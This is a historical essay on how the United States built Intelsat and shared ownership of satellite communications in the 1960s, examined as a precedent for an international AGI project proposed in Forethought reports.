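# Intelsat and the US-led internationalization of satellite communications as a precedent for AI

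## What was Intelsat, and what did the United States have to share?

Intelsat was the international body that owned the first global communications satellite system. The United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in August 1964 under two temporary accords, known as the interim agreements. One was between governments, and the other was between the telecommunications operators that would put up the money. Members invested capital, paid for the circuits they used and earned a return. The American member was a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), which began with a majority of the votes and ran the system for the other members. A permanent treaty and operating agreement, known as the definitive agreements, took effect in 1973. They reduced the American share of the vote and took management away from Comsat. In 2001 the members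 turned the organization into a private company.

AI policy researchers took up this history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI. Scholars considering how several countries might build very capable AI together had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. The report argues that these are poor comparisons because people will probably use such AI mainly for commerce. Satellite communications were both profitable and strategically important, and the country that dominated the field still chose to share ownership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that borrows heavily from Intelsat. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026),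 the attraction is that the United States would make the daily decisions while other countries would have real influence over a few large ones. Forethought presents most of the series as work in progress and does not currently plan to continue this line of research.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which these texts define in two ways. In the 2025 report, it means AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work that has economic value. In the 2026 note, the AI must also do the work more cheaply than people. Both definitions require AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people can do. In a joint AI project, several governments fund and oversee an effort to build AGI or the most advanced AI of its day. In the 2026 note, that oversight must be "meaningful", which would presumably rule out a national project with a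 few foreign investors.

Intelsat's history runs through these dates:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
| 1958 | The United States launches SCORE, the first communications satellite |
| 1962 | AT&T's Telstar relays television across the Atlantic; Congress passes the Communications Satellite Act |
| 1963 | Comsat incorporates; Syncom 2 reaches synchronous orbit |
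| 1964 | Comsat sells its shares; the interim agreements create Intelsat |
| 1965 | Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, begins service |
| 1969 | Intelsat achieves global coverage; talks on permanent terms begin |
| 1971 | The definitive agreements open for signature; the Soviet Union sets up a rival, Intersputnik |
| 1973 | The definitive agreements take effect |
| 1979 | Comsat's transitional role as manager ends |
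| 2001 | Intelsat becomes a private company |

### How the satellites worked

The radio frequencies that can carry a television picture or hundreds of telephone calls travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them. A satellite gets around this because two stations on opposite sides of an ocean can both have a clear line to it. The early alternative was cable. The first transatlantic telephone cable, TAT-1, opened in 1956, cost $30–50 million and carried 36 calls at a time, according to the historian David Whalen's *Communications Satellites*. John Pierce, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had estimated around 1955 that one satellite might carry a thousand calls.

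A cable costs more the longer it is, but a satellite link costs the same whether the two stations are 500 or 5,000 kilometres apart, as Reiger and Meckling (1961) pointed out in *Economic Aspects of Communication Satellite Systems*, a study for NASA. They concluded that satellites would beat undersea cables on all but short routes if the number of channels was large, but they were much less sure that customers would fill the channels.

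The simplest kind of satellite is passive, a large surface that reflects signals back to Earth. An active satellite receives the signal, amplifies it and sends it down again with far better quality. Every commercial system has used active satellites. Intelsat's members jointly owned the space segment, which consists of the satellites and the equipment that tracks and controls them. Countries owned their own earth stations. Each end of a link has an earth station, which consists of an antenna, its electronics and its connection to the local telephone network. American law had already separated the space segment from earth stations in 1962, two years before Intelsat existed.

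Engineers disagreed about how high to put the satellites. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes as long to circle the Earth as the Earth takes to turn, so it appears fixed in the sky. Each of these geostationary satellites covers nearly a third of the Earth's surface, and three can cover almost all of the inhabited world. The British writer Arthur C. Clarke had described such a system in 1945. The alternative was a fleet at medium altitude, a few thousand kilometres up. Satellites are easier to launch to that height, but they move across the sky and soon drop below the horizon. Continuous service therefore takes dozens of them, and each earth station needs one antenna to follow the satellite in use, another to pick up the next, and a spare.

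The fullest contemporary comparison comes from hearings that the House Committee on Science and Astronautics published as *Commercial Communications Satellites* (1962). Gordon Murphy, who managed the Syncom satellite programme at Hughes Aircraft, gave the committee these estimates for a first worldwide system with twenty earth stations:

| | Medium altitude | Geostationary |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | 40 | 3 |
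| Antennas per earth station | At least 3, moving | 1, fixed |
| Cost of one earth station | $12 million | $1 million |
| Satellites and launches, per year | $88 million | $30 million |
| Earth stations, per year over 20 years | $12 million | $1 million |
| Total per year | $100 million | $31 million |

Murphy assumed that medium-altitude and geostationary satellites would both last two years and that half of all launches would fail. An $8.5 million rocket would carry five medium-altitude satellites costing $500,000 each, so keeping forty working would take sixteen launches and $176 million every two years. A geostationary satellite would cost three times as much as a medium-altitude one and need its own rocket, but three launches a year would be enough.

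Hughes was selling the geostationary design, which nobody had yet flown. Murphy conceded that the analysis was not rigorous. It assumed that an untried satellite was as likely to succeed as a proven type. The $1 million estimate for an earth station also looks low, since Whalen puts the big early ones at up to $10 million. A congressman at the same hearing recalled recent testimony from an Air Force general and an assistant secretary of defense that a medium-altitude system would be ready sooner. Still, Comsat chose the geostationary design for its first satellites, partly because of cost, and it soon became the only serious option.

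Most of the gap in Murphy's totals comes from satellites and launches, but the cost of an earth station mattered more for who could take part, since each country would pay for its own. A geostationary satellite also allows multiple access, which means that any station in its coverage area can connect to any other, so a small country does not have to route its calls through a richer one. But *Economic Problems of Establishing a Communications Satellite System* (Johnson 1962), a RAND Corporation paper, warned that if the United States insisted on many ground stations around the world, another country might have a working system first.

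The geostationary design's one real technical drawback was delay. The Lenkurt Demodulator (1966), an engineering newsletter, put the one-way trip through such a satellite at about 50,000 miles, which delays a voice by 265 milliseconds. Callers would not tolerate a delay of more than about 400 milliseconds, so a telephone call could make only one satellite hop. Satellites at medium altitude have less than a third of the delay. Delay hardly matters for television and data.

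### How far ahead the Americans were

The United States launched SCORE on 18 December 1958, and it broadcast a recorded Christmas greeting from President Eisenhower. Echo 1, a passive reflector launched in August 1960, was the first satellite to relay a live voice, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission records. Courier 1B, launched that October, could receive messages and send them on, but only as teletype. AT&T's Telstar, launched in July 1962, and NASA's Relay 1, launched that December, showed that a satellite communications business was possible. Both were active satellites that could carry telephone calls and television, and they orbited well below geostationary height.

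Hughes built three Syncoms for NASA at a cost of about $4 million. The first failed in February 1963, when the motor meant to put it into its final orbit apparently wrecked the electronics. Syncom 2 reached synchronous orbit that July and carried a single voice channel across the Atlantic. Syncom 3 left Cape Canaveral on 19 August 1964, one day before governments signed the agreements that created Intelsat. Quest (2025), a spaceflight history quarterly, calls it the first official geostationary satellite. In October the satellite relayed the Tokyo Olympics to the United States. By then two Telstars, two Relays and two Syncoms had worked in space, and no other country had anything comparable.

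The rockets were a separate advantage and harder to copy. The Delta, which launched the Telstars, Relays and Syncoms, was a Thor ballistic missile with extra stages on top. Unlike a missile, a satellite needs a further push at the top of its climb to stay up, so even a country with missiles had more to develop. The rockets also gave the American government leverage over American companies. AT&T paid for Telstar but had to buy the launch from NASA. Pierce recalls in SMECC's *Telstar, A History* that several firms offered to launch the satellite for a fee, but NASA "really controlled the boosters". AT&T therefore changed its plans in order to bid for NASA's Relay contract, which it lost to RCA.

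The American government had a monopoly on launcher technology only outside the Soviet Union, a qualification Forethought omits. The Soviet Union had put up the first satellite and could lift heavier loads, but its communications satellites were less advanced. Joseph Pelton, in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, remembers the early ones in a Moscow museum as clunky "washing machines", well behind what Hughes and other American firms were making. Pelton worked for Comsat in the 1960s, so he is not neutral, but Forethought also finds that the Soviet Union lagged in this field and that Washington knew it. The Soviet Union also had less reason to hurry, because most of its long-distance traffic stayed inside its own borders. In 1967 it opened a satellite television network for domestic viewers.

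Europe had neither the satellites nor a rocket to launch them. Its governments paid for space research and for a while considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind to make the threat believable. The European rocket Ariane arrived only in time for Intelsat's fifth generation of satellites, and Pelton attributes its development partly to the wish to sell launches to Intelsat. The United States could put a satellite over the Atlantic on its own, but it needed European partners to connect calls at the other end. AT&T had already persuaded its European cable partners to build earth stations for the Telstar tests, and by the time Early Bird flew there were stations in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan.

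### The company that held the American share

President Kennedy signed the law behind Comsat, the U.S. Congress's *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, on 31 August of that year. Congress made it national policy to set up a commercial satellite system as quickly as practicable, "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries", and to pay attention to poorer countries as well as rich ones. The United States would participate through a private, for-profit corporation that was explicitly not a government agency. This corporation, Comsat, could own and operate satellites by itself or with foreign governments and businesses. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation* calls it a "carrier's carrier" because it sold circuits wholesale to telephone and telegraph companies (common carriers), which resold them to the public.

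The company was private but not independent of the government. Congress told the President to supervise its dealings with foreign governments to keep them in line with American foreign policy. NASA would launch its satellites for a fee. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, would approve the technical design and oversee prices.

The ownership rules were a compromise between people who wanted the carriers to run the system and people who feared carrier control. Congress reserved half of the shares for carriers that the FCC approved and offered the other half to the public, where no holder could own more than 10 percent of the company. The board had fifteen directors, all American citizens. The carriers elected six, the public shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more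 than three candidates. This limit mattered most for AT&T, which could otherwise have hoped to fill the carriers' seats by itself. At the end of 1972, after many other carriers had sold their shares, AT&T still held about 2.9 million of the company's 10 million shares.

Comsat incorporated on 1 February 1963. Its first chairman, Leo Welch, had chaired Standard Oil of New Jersey, and its first president, Joseph Charyk, had been under secretary of the Air Force. On 2 June 1964, Comsat sold 10 million shares at $20 each, raising $200 million, or about $196 million after costs. By Comsat's account, investors asked for more than the whole issue on the first day, and the public half ended up with over 130,000 holders, while 163 carriers bought the rest. The money was meant to pay for dozens of medium-altitude satellites, and Comsat had raised it eleven weeks before any foreign partner signed.

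## Why did the United States choose an international system?

By the time Comsat sold its shares in June 1964, American presidents had been promising the world a satellite system for three years. AT&T had forced the government to address the issue in the summer of 1960, when it told the FCC that it planned a global satellite network and asked for permission to launch an experimental satellite. According to Whalen, this surprised the government, which had no policy on satellite communications. The budget that Kennedy inherited in January 1961 contained no public money for research on communications satellites. The Eisenhower administration had arranged for a private company, in practice AT&T, to spend $10 million on it. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which advised the President on space policy, described this arrangement in the COMSAT History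 Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984). Around 23 March 1961, his staff recommended that the government pay for the research instead.

AT&T was the obvious company to build a satellite system, because it owned most of the American telephone network and carried almost all the international calls that began in the United States. Its engineers favoured medium-altitude satellites. According to the Mercurians' *That's As High As It Will Ever Get*, Pierce had considered the geostationary orbit but did not expect it to be practical soon, because the satellites would need a powerful rocket and controls to hold them in position. Forethought thinks that letting AT&T go ahead would probably have been the fastest way to an international system, though not to a global one, since most overseas calls ran between the United States and Europe. The alternative to Intelsat would therefore have been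 international too. As with undersea cables, AT&T would have made private deals with one foreign telephone administration at a time.

### The decision, 1960–1962

An early argument for something broader appeared in a November 1960 staff report for the Senate space committee, which Lyndon Johnson, then the vice president-elect, still chaired. Most of the report dealt with radio frequencies, but Grosselin, in an article for the *Space Force Journal*, points to its argument that satellites could help the United States compete for world opinion in the Cold War if they served all nations.

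Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, and the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs began to fail five days later. On 20 April, Kennedy asked Johnson to find a space programme "in which we could win". Johnson received conflicting advice. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun thought American rockets were five to eight years behind Soviet ones and wanted to put everything else on the "back burner" for a moon landing. Congressman Overton Brooks wanted to put communications, weather and navigation satellites to work at once, and predicted that if a nation controlled the world's communications, its language would become universal. Johnson recommended both the moon landing and the satellites. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, wrote to Johnson that communications satellites gave the "greatest promise in capturing the initiative in space from the USSR".

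In his 25 May speech to Congress, best known for its call for a moon landing, Kennedy also asked for $50 million to speed up the use of communications satellites. He spoke of the effect of space achievements on "the minds of men everywhere" (quoted by COMARA, an association of former Comsat staff, 2024). He promised a service that would reach remote parts of the Earth, but did not propose that other countries own any of it.

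Three weeks later, Kennedy asked Johnson for a government-wide policy, including recommendations on the "nature and diversity of ownership" (*Letter to the Vice President*, 15 June 1961). Kennedy wanted a global service that gave particular attention to the Americas and "newly developing nations throughout the world". Welsh gathered officials from ten agencies to draft the policy, and Kennedy published it on 24 July. *United States of America Contributions to the Growth of Communications Satellite Technology* (1968), a White House staff report from the Office of Telecommunications Management, reproduces its central offer: "I again invite all nations to participate in a communication satellite system". The policy also promised affordable service in places where providing it would lose money.

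The United States then took the idea to the United Nations. According to Slotten's *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (2015), the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1721 on 20 December 1961. In Part D, which the United States sponsored, the Assembly endorsed the principle that satellite communications should be available to all nations as soon as practicable and without discrimination. American officials later cited Part D as one of the statements defining their aims.

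All of this left open what participation would mean. Welsh admitted to the COMSAT History Project that the drafters of the 1962 law "weren't very specific" about whether foreign countries would own part of the system or only their own ground stations. As Forethought writes, the United States committed itself to an international project before it had a serious plan for one. It had committed only to global service and some kind of cooperation. Either a majority-American consortium with foreign shareholders or a wholly American system with foreign customers could meet that commitment.

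### The quarrel over ownership

The departments argued for much of 1961 about the narrower question of whether the government or private investors should own the American part. According to Forethought, the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it feared that a new law would cause delay. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign powers itself, and because it thought a public body would look better abroad. The Justice Department also wanted public ownership because it worried about monopoly.

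Welsh remembered much less conflict. He recalled that Defense and State were "quite satisfied" with the administration's bill, and that Justice was particularly pleased because he and Nicholas Katzenbach, a Justice Department official, had testified against an unsupervised private monopoly. The dissenters, in his account, were NASA and the FCC, which wanted to restrict ownership to the telephone and telegraph carriers. Welsh was describing his own bill 23 years later and had reason to remember it as popular. The two accounts may also describe different stages, with the departments starting far apart and later accepting the compromise. Welsh's group dropped government ownership partly because its members were sure that Congress would reject it.

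Senator Wayne Morse argued for government ownership. Senator Robert Kerr introduced a rival bill that would have sold shares to carriers for $1 million each, which Welsh thought would give AT&T control of the company. Kennedy saw some merit in carrier ownership because carriers could spread the early losses across their existing business and so charge less. But in the *Letter to the President of the Senate* (1962), which accompanied the administration's bill, he called the system "a government-created monopoly" and argued that it would be wrong to limit ownership to a few companies when public money had developed the technology. Congress settled on Comsat's half-and-half ownership split. The House passed the bill by 354 votes to 9 and the Senate by 66 to 11.

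### What Washington wanted

Prestige is the explanation best supported by the record. Rusk's letter, Kennedy's request to Johnson and the May speech were all about the contest with the Soviet Union, and Welsh gave the same reason, saying that this was a part of space in which the Americans were "a little bit ahead". Whalen goes further in *The Origins of Satellite Communications 1945-1965*, arguing that AT&T and Hughes had developed most of the technology privately, that a market already existed, and that the government stepped in to show that it was in the space race and that its billions would buy something useful. Prestige explains the hurry and the public money better than it explains the shared ownership, because a purely American success would also have brought prestige. AT&T's Telstar did so in July 1962, when its first television broadcast across the Atlantic carried a Kennedy press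 conference.

The wish for influence in newly independent countries explains more of the choice. Long-distance lines in those countries were often unreliable or missing, and Western European powers controlled many of the lines that existed. A satellite would let a former colony call abroad without going through London or Paris. According to Grosselin, Senator Albert Gore Sr. told Congress that the system would help win the loyalty of the "one-third uncommitted part of the world". The head of the United States Information Agency, which ran the government's publicity abroad, testified that the agency could not afford to broadcast by satellite if AT&T charged anything like its cable prices.

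This motive accounts well for the promise to serve unprofitable places. But to benefit, a poor country needed an affordable circuit and an earth station, which it could have had without a vote. Within a month of the 1962 law, American officials had decided to leave developing countries out of the negotiations.

Officials also worried about AT&T. In early 1961, Welsh's staff objected that a private company would have a monopoly with no provision for regulating it. Congress dealt with that problem domestically by creating Comsat. But AT&T had also always negotiated directly with foreign telephone administrations, and the State Department and NASA thought the federal government should oversee talks of such political importance. Once governments were involved in the talks, some kind of agreement between them became much more likely.

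Two officials involved disagreed about what would have happened otherwise. Leonard Jaffe, who ran NASA's communications satellite programme, thought AT&T would have paid for a system itself and was not sure a law was needed, according to the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Leonard Jaffe* (1985). Welsh saw no reason to expect early profits and thought waiting for private companies would have caused years of delay. AT&T's 1960 filing seems to support Jaffe's view, at least for the Atlantic, but it offers little evidence about Africa or South America.

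The military motive fits the evidence least well. Forethought writes that the armed forces wanted a geostationary system because it would have wide coverage and simple, perhaps portable, ground stations. The Defense Department did have a geostationary project, Advent, but cancelled it in 1962 after delays and cost overruns. Jaffe recalled that the department then doubted whether the orbit was useful for telephone calls. By April 1963 it was planning its own medium-altitude system. In May 1964, Chet Holifield, who chaired the House subcommittee on military operations, warned President Johnson that Comsat might choose synchronous satellites, "in which case the military specifications will not be met". If the military wanted a geostationary commercial system in 1961, it had apparently changed its mind before Comsat chose.

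Military use also made the project harder to share with other countries. Early in 1964, American officials explored putting government traffic, including military traffic, on Comsat's satellites. Sweden and Austria reportedly replied that they could not join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had pressed Welsh for a satellite policy as early as April 1961. But Welsh recalled that McNamara wanted better military communications, which did not require foreign co-owners.

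### What the Americans could not do alone

Foreign governments had some leverage because the United States needed partners at the other end of a call. In most countries, a government post and telephone administration ran the network. That administration would have to build an earth station or let someone else build one, and it would decide how to divide calls between satellite and cable. Countries also had to set aside radio frequencies for satellites through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency in which each country had one vote.

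When European administrations joined the Telstar and Relay tests, nobody knew whether satellites would work as a business, Jaffe told the COMSAT History Project. The French copied AT&T's station at Andover, Maine, and hired AT&T to help install it. The British designed their own at Goonhilly. Jaffe thought rivalry was a big reason for both efforts, since neither country wanted the other to get ahead. He estimated that without those stations, Intelsat's initial ground network would have taken several more years to build.

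Forethought emphasizes that foreign governments had put no substantial pressure on Washington, which did not consult them before committing itself. That seems right for 1961 and 1962. But the United States needed foreign consent from the beginning, and it was mainly free to decide what to offer in return.

In February 1964, US officials were still weighing whether European countries should invest in the satellite system or lease channels on it. Comsat and the government had at first assumed that these countries would invest. When Comsat began planning an early satellite for 1965, several of them asked about leasing instead. Interest in investing then revived, largely because Britain seemed willing. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a meeting with European governments in Rome, said that leasing would be simpler and "would retain maximum managerial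 control in the United States". US officials were nevertheless prepared to discuss investment, provided that it did not delay the system.

The paper gives two reasons that help explain the choice: some European participation was desirable "for a commercially viable system", and the United States wanted a single global system with no competitors. American officials expected their bargaining power to be greatest in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on launchers and satellite technology, and they knew that the Europeans wanted to make sure that monopoly ended. Part-ownership presumably gave European countries a reason to bring their traffic to the American system rather than build another. The United States needed their cooperation and judged it worth sharing ownership to get it.

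### Did going international decide the orbit?

Forethought argues that the American government used Intelsat to push for geostationary satellites over AT&T's medium-altitude design, which made satellite communications accessible to poor countries. Grosselin similarly writes that Comsat chose the geostationary design "in deference to the wishes of the developing nations". Forethought draws the lesson that a joint AI project could also encourage safe and beneficial uses of AI, by funding them, creating markets for them and banning dangerous ones.

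The dates fit neither account well. NASA had hired Hughes to build Syncom by mid-1961, three years before Intelsat existed. Hughes told the House Subcommittee on Applications that NASA was also paying for more advanced work towards a stationary satellite. Comsat, meanwhile, raised its capital for a medium-altitude fleet, which Jaffe remembered as 40 or 50 satellites. Under the plan in the State Department's February 1964 position paper, Comsat would start a limited service over the North Atlantic in 1965 while work continued on medium-altitude systems. In September 1965 it would choose the basic global system, either extending the early service with synchronous satellites or building a medium-altitude system. The officials expected global coverage in 1966–67 either way, so they evidently did not think their foreign policy depended on the geostationary orbit. A month after the paper, the department's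 legal adviser, Abram Chayes, was still discussing a possible fleet of 24 medium-altitude satellites.

Developing countries were not in a position to insist either. Comsat had ordered Early Bird, a geostationary satellite, before anyone signed the interim agreements. Nineteen states had signed by the end of 1964, according to the list accompanying Johnson's *Statement by the President Giving Highlights of His Report on Communications Satellites*. None was in Africa or Latin America, and the only Asian signatories were Israel and Japan. European governments had more influence, but according to Jaffe they at first followed AT&T on technical questions, and AT&T wanted medium-altitude satellites. An international vote in 1962 might well have gone against the geostationary design.

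Engineering tests did more to settle the matter. AT&T had data suggesting that callers would not accept the delay on a geostationary link. NASA doubted this and commissioned a trial on the Stanford Research Institute's internal telephone system. The trial showed that much of the trouble came from echo suppressors, the switches that stop callers from hearing their own voices echoed back. The mechanical suppressors then in use were too slow for satellite calls, so the institute developed an electronic version that worked better. NASA, the FCC and AT&T then added artificial delay to real transatlantic calls and found that customers tolerated it. After Syncom 2 also worked, Comsat "essentially bought one more SYNCOM", as Jaffe told the COMSAT History Project.

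A weaker version of the steering argument holds. The American government paid for Syncom and the delay tests while AT&T, the strongest company in the field, preferred another design. Congress then created Comsat, a buyer that AT&T did not control, and Comsat turned down a joint offer from AT&T and RCA for a medium-altitude satellite. If AT&T had owned the system, it might have stayed with its own design for years. But these steps relied on American research funding and company law, and they needed no foreign partners. The promise of global service may have made Comsat value cheap earth stations more highly, though cost alone was reason enough to value them.

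Politics can also hold a technology back. Wasserman's doctoral thesis, *Satellite communications* (1979), describes the years from 1961 to 1971 as "pre-emptive underdevelopment". In this account, the American government, the American carriers and the Western European governments wanted satellites to develop fast enough to head off rival systems, but not so far that they threatened existing interests or gave more countries a claim to share control. Jaffe's complaint that Comsat's early satellites were cautious extensions of Syncom is consistent with this account, although a new company with shareholders might have been cautious anyway. If Wasserman is right, a joint project can steer a technology in a direction that depends on what its dominant members want to protect.

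Jaffe thought the expected technology had mostly shaped the institution, rather than the reverse. The idea of one global system "was predicated on a low altitude, multi-satellite system". Low-altitude satellites pass over much of the world, so a fleet big enough to serve the Atlantic could also serve many other places, and a second fleet would largely duplicate the first. Much of this reasoning did not apply to geostationary satellites, because a single country could buy one for its own territory, as Canada did in 1972.

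## How was the 1964 agreement reached in two years?

When Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, the State Department had one official working full-time on space communications, William Gilbert Carter, a lawyer who had joined the department that summer and knew nothing about telecommunications. Carter recalled in Nina Seavey's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985) that "there really was no plan at all" behind the law's broad language about cooperation. Governments signed the interim agreements just under two years after the act passed.

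The law also left some doubt about who would negotiate. The Senate's draft gave Comsat the active role and the State Department an advisory one. Carter and Abram Chayes, the department's legal adviser, therefore prepared testimony for Rusk arguing that because the President conducts foreign policy, the Secretary of State may decide when a negotiation is political enough for the department to lead it. Friendly senators repeated the argument on the floor. The department could then use it to claim the right to lead, but Comsat contested that claim until shortly before the signing.

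### From three countries to a European bloc

In September 1962, Britain and Canada sent a joint note asking for exploratory talks. Some American officials wanted to refuse because they had no idea what to say. Carter argued that the United States could hardly decline after promising the world a shared system. He drafted a position paper that, as he remembered it, 14 agencies cleared. According to records that Slotten cites, the three countries met in Washington on 29–31 October, as the Cuban missile crisis was ending. The Americans gave a first answer to the ownership question, which the law had left open. They said that other countries could own part of the satellites, as well as their own earth stations, and could share in decisions. Their offer on contracts was more guarded.

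The British then offered to report on the talks to CEPT, the association of European post and telephone administrations. Carter did not want Britain to become the American spokesman, so he and a colleague spent more than two weeks in Europe in late 1962, making the same presentation in several capitals and at a CEPT meeting in Germany. The telephone officials there were used to settling such matters privately with AT&T and did not welcome the diplomats who also attended. Philip Graham, who chaired the group setting up Comsat, also objected to Carter's trip. He was close to the American carriers and preferred separate deals with each country. He wrote to Rusk to ask why somebody called Carter was running around Europe discussing Comsat's future.

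Carter thought the tour ended the bilateral approach by showing European governments that the Americans could pick them off one at a time, but he may overstate its effect. Commonwealth governments had already recommended in April 1962 that Britain and Australia talk to Europe about satellites, and by early December British officials were discussing a possible European organization, as Slotten's sources show. In 1963 the governments formed the European Conference on Satellite Communications, which had met twice by early August and eventually had 22 members. Together the members controlled the foreign end of most American overseas calls, which none of them could offer alone.

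Comsat approached the telephone administrations anyway. Its chairman, Leo Welch, and president, Joseph Charyk, met French officials in Paris in May 1963 as part of a planned round of visits to Canada and the main European countries. By August, American diplomats reported that the Europeans wanted a single multilateral agreement. By mid-October there was a proposal for Comsat to manage the system under the guidance of an administrative council, which is close to what governments signed in August 1964.

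### Why the UN and poorer countries were left out

The United States had gone to the United Nations in 1961 to have the principle of global access endorsed, but it did not want to negotiate there. Some State Department officials favoured a UN-style forum in which each country had one vote, and some developing countries wanted the UN or its telecommunications agency, the ITU, to host the talks. Carter's side thought a UN-style forum would become "a debating society" and go on for years without agreement. Carter recalled that the administration, Comsat and the carriers all agreed on this, which was unusual. The Europeans had little reason to object, since votes weighted by money or traffic suited them too. Slotten notes that Britain took the International Monetary Fund as its model.

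The Americans chose as partners the countries whose participation the system needed to pay for itself: those of Western Europe and Canada, and then Japan and Australia. Carter and Comsat officials met the Japanese and the Australians in Tokyo, probably in February or March 1964.

The United States could not avoid a vote of all countries on radio frequencies, which the ITU allocated at a conference in Geneva from 7 October to 8 November 1963. Carter feared that poor countries would see no reason to give up frequencies for a system they did not expect to use, and that the Europeans might stall while their industries caught up. As a demonstration, the Americans ran a telephone line from the conference hall to a navy ship in Spain, which relayed calls through a Syncom satellite to the United States and on to the UN in New York. For a week, delegates could call their ambassadors there. The conference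 allocated enough frequencies for a commercial system. Carter believed the demonstration also settled the choice of synchronous satellites, but American officials still considered that choice open four months later.

Carter insisted that the Americans had the absent countries in mind. He said they pressed the Europeans, who would have been content with a "North Atlantic Club", to accept open membership. The published treaty, the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), partly supports his account. Any ITU member could join, and existing members' quotas would shrink to make room, so poor countries could get satellite service and a small share. But the original quotas of all later members combined could not exceed 17 percent, which left the countries that wrote the rules with at least 83 percent of the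 votes.

Many countries signed just before the six-month signing period ended. A UK Parliament list of signatures shows that India, Indonesia and Ethiopia signed on 19 February 1965, one day before the deadline. After the deadline, the Interim Committee could set the financial terms for newcomers.

### The meeting in Rome

The European Conference invited the United States and Canada to meet it in Rome on 10 February 1964. Officially this was not a negotiation, and the American delegation had no authority to agree to anything. But in its position paper, the State Department wrote that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", while the American monopoly lasted. The department expected the Europeans to press hard for assurances about the permanent organization, and thought the United States might have to give them in return for Comsat managing the interim system.

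The United States was at the peak of its power, but it proposed to call the arrangements "interim" rather than settle the permanent terms at once. Carter thought this was one of two decisions that made an early agreement possible; the other was to write two agreements instead of one. The Europeans feared "perpetual domination by US technology". They would have fought over every clause of a permanent treaty, because it would have fixed their position when it was weakest. The interim arrangements gave them satellite service immediately and another chance to negotiate when they might have their own launcher.

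The Americans gave up the chance to lock in their advantage "to get agreement", Carter said, because Congress and the White House wanted a working system quickly. The position paper also described the department's own ideas about permanent terms as "still not very far advanced". Comsat, for its part, hoped that if it ran the system well, members would want it to continue. So each side expected the second round to favor it.

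Under the bargain, Comsat managed the system and the United States held a majority of the votes. In return, the Interim Committee had to report by 1 January 1969 on permanent arrangements, including whether to create an organization with a general conference and an international staff. The United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and members would try to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. The Europeans also obtained guarantees that any permanent organization would protect members' investments and give every party an opportunity to contribute to general policy. The guarantees did not cover how votes would be divided or who would manage the satellites.

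### Comsat's last attempt at separate talks

In Rome, the Europeans proposed sending a group to the United States to negotiate in March or early April. The American delegation agreed. Comsat then decided it did not like the idea, and on 5 March Chayes wrote to Egidio Ortona, the Italian official who spoke for the European Conference, suggesting informal bilateral sessions instead. His stated reason was that Comsat was busy preparing to sell its shares. Ortona replied on 14 March that the Europeans were "determined to negotiate in common".

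Chayes described the difficulty this caused in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*, dated 16 March. The Europeans were irritated, and a British diplomat had said that London and Paris considered the political stake "enormous" because they agreed on every point and were leading the rest of Europe. But if the State Department forced Comsat to negotiate, it would take the blame for the result, and most of Congress wanted it to be involved as little as possible. A week later, Chayes told the Europeans that an American delegation would arrive on 6 April.

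### The proposal for a military share

The Americans who took a draft of the interim agreement around London, Paris, Bonn and Rome in March 1964 also brought a proposal for the Defense Department to buy circuits on Comsat's satellites. The circuits would form a network linking federal agencies in peace and in nuclear war. According to a memorandum to President Johnson of 13 March, published in the US State Department's document collection *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, the Defense Department and Comsat had largely agreed on terms. Congressman Holifield, who opposed the plan, said its appeal was that the Pentagon could put off paying for its own satellites and Comsat would have a large customer before it had a system.

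The European Conference discussed the proposal briefly and decided it was a "political non-starter", according to a British diplomat quoted by Chayes. Neutral Sweden and Austria had reportedly refused to join a half-military system. Chayes still thought a deal was possible if it left open the option of separate military satellites. He also noticed that the proposal gave the Pentagon a reason to support the State Department against Comsat on the form of the talks, since the Pentagon's own deal depended on not annoying the Europeans.

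Opposition to the plan for a shared satellite then grew in Washington. James O'Connell, the President's telecommunications adviser, warned around June that it made American talk of a peaceful global system look "hypocritical" and could drive other countries away. Donald Hornig, the science adviser, also thought separate systems would be better for foreign relations. Richard Colino, then a lawyer at the FCC, said in Seavey's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985) that Charyk lost all credibility within the government by backing the plan, because nobody could recruit foreign partners while refusing to say what half of the satellite was for.

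The agreements signed in August reserved nothing for the military, and the Defense Department went on to build its own satellites. The Europeans were only part of the reason. Holifield reported that most of the experts his subcommittee heard doubted that sharing would save money, and that waiting for Comsat to choose a design would delay the military by a year or more. But the involvement of foreign partners gave American critics of the sharing plan an argument they would not have had against a purely national system.

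### The talks with Moscow

The United States had first proposed talks with the Soviet Union in February 1963. Moscow accepted a year later, in the same month as the Rome meeting. Chayes suspected that the European negotiations had prompted Moscow to accept, and recommended holding the Soviet talks in June 1964. By then, he wrote, the other negotiations should have advanced far enough that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal".

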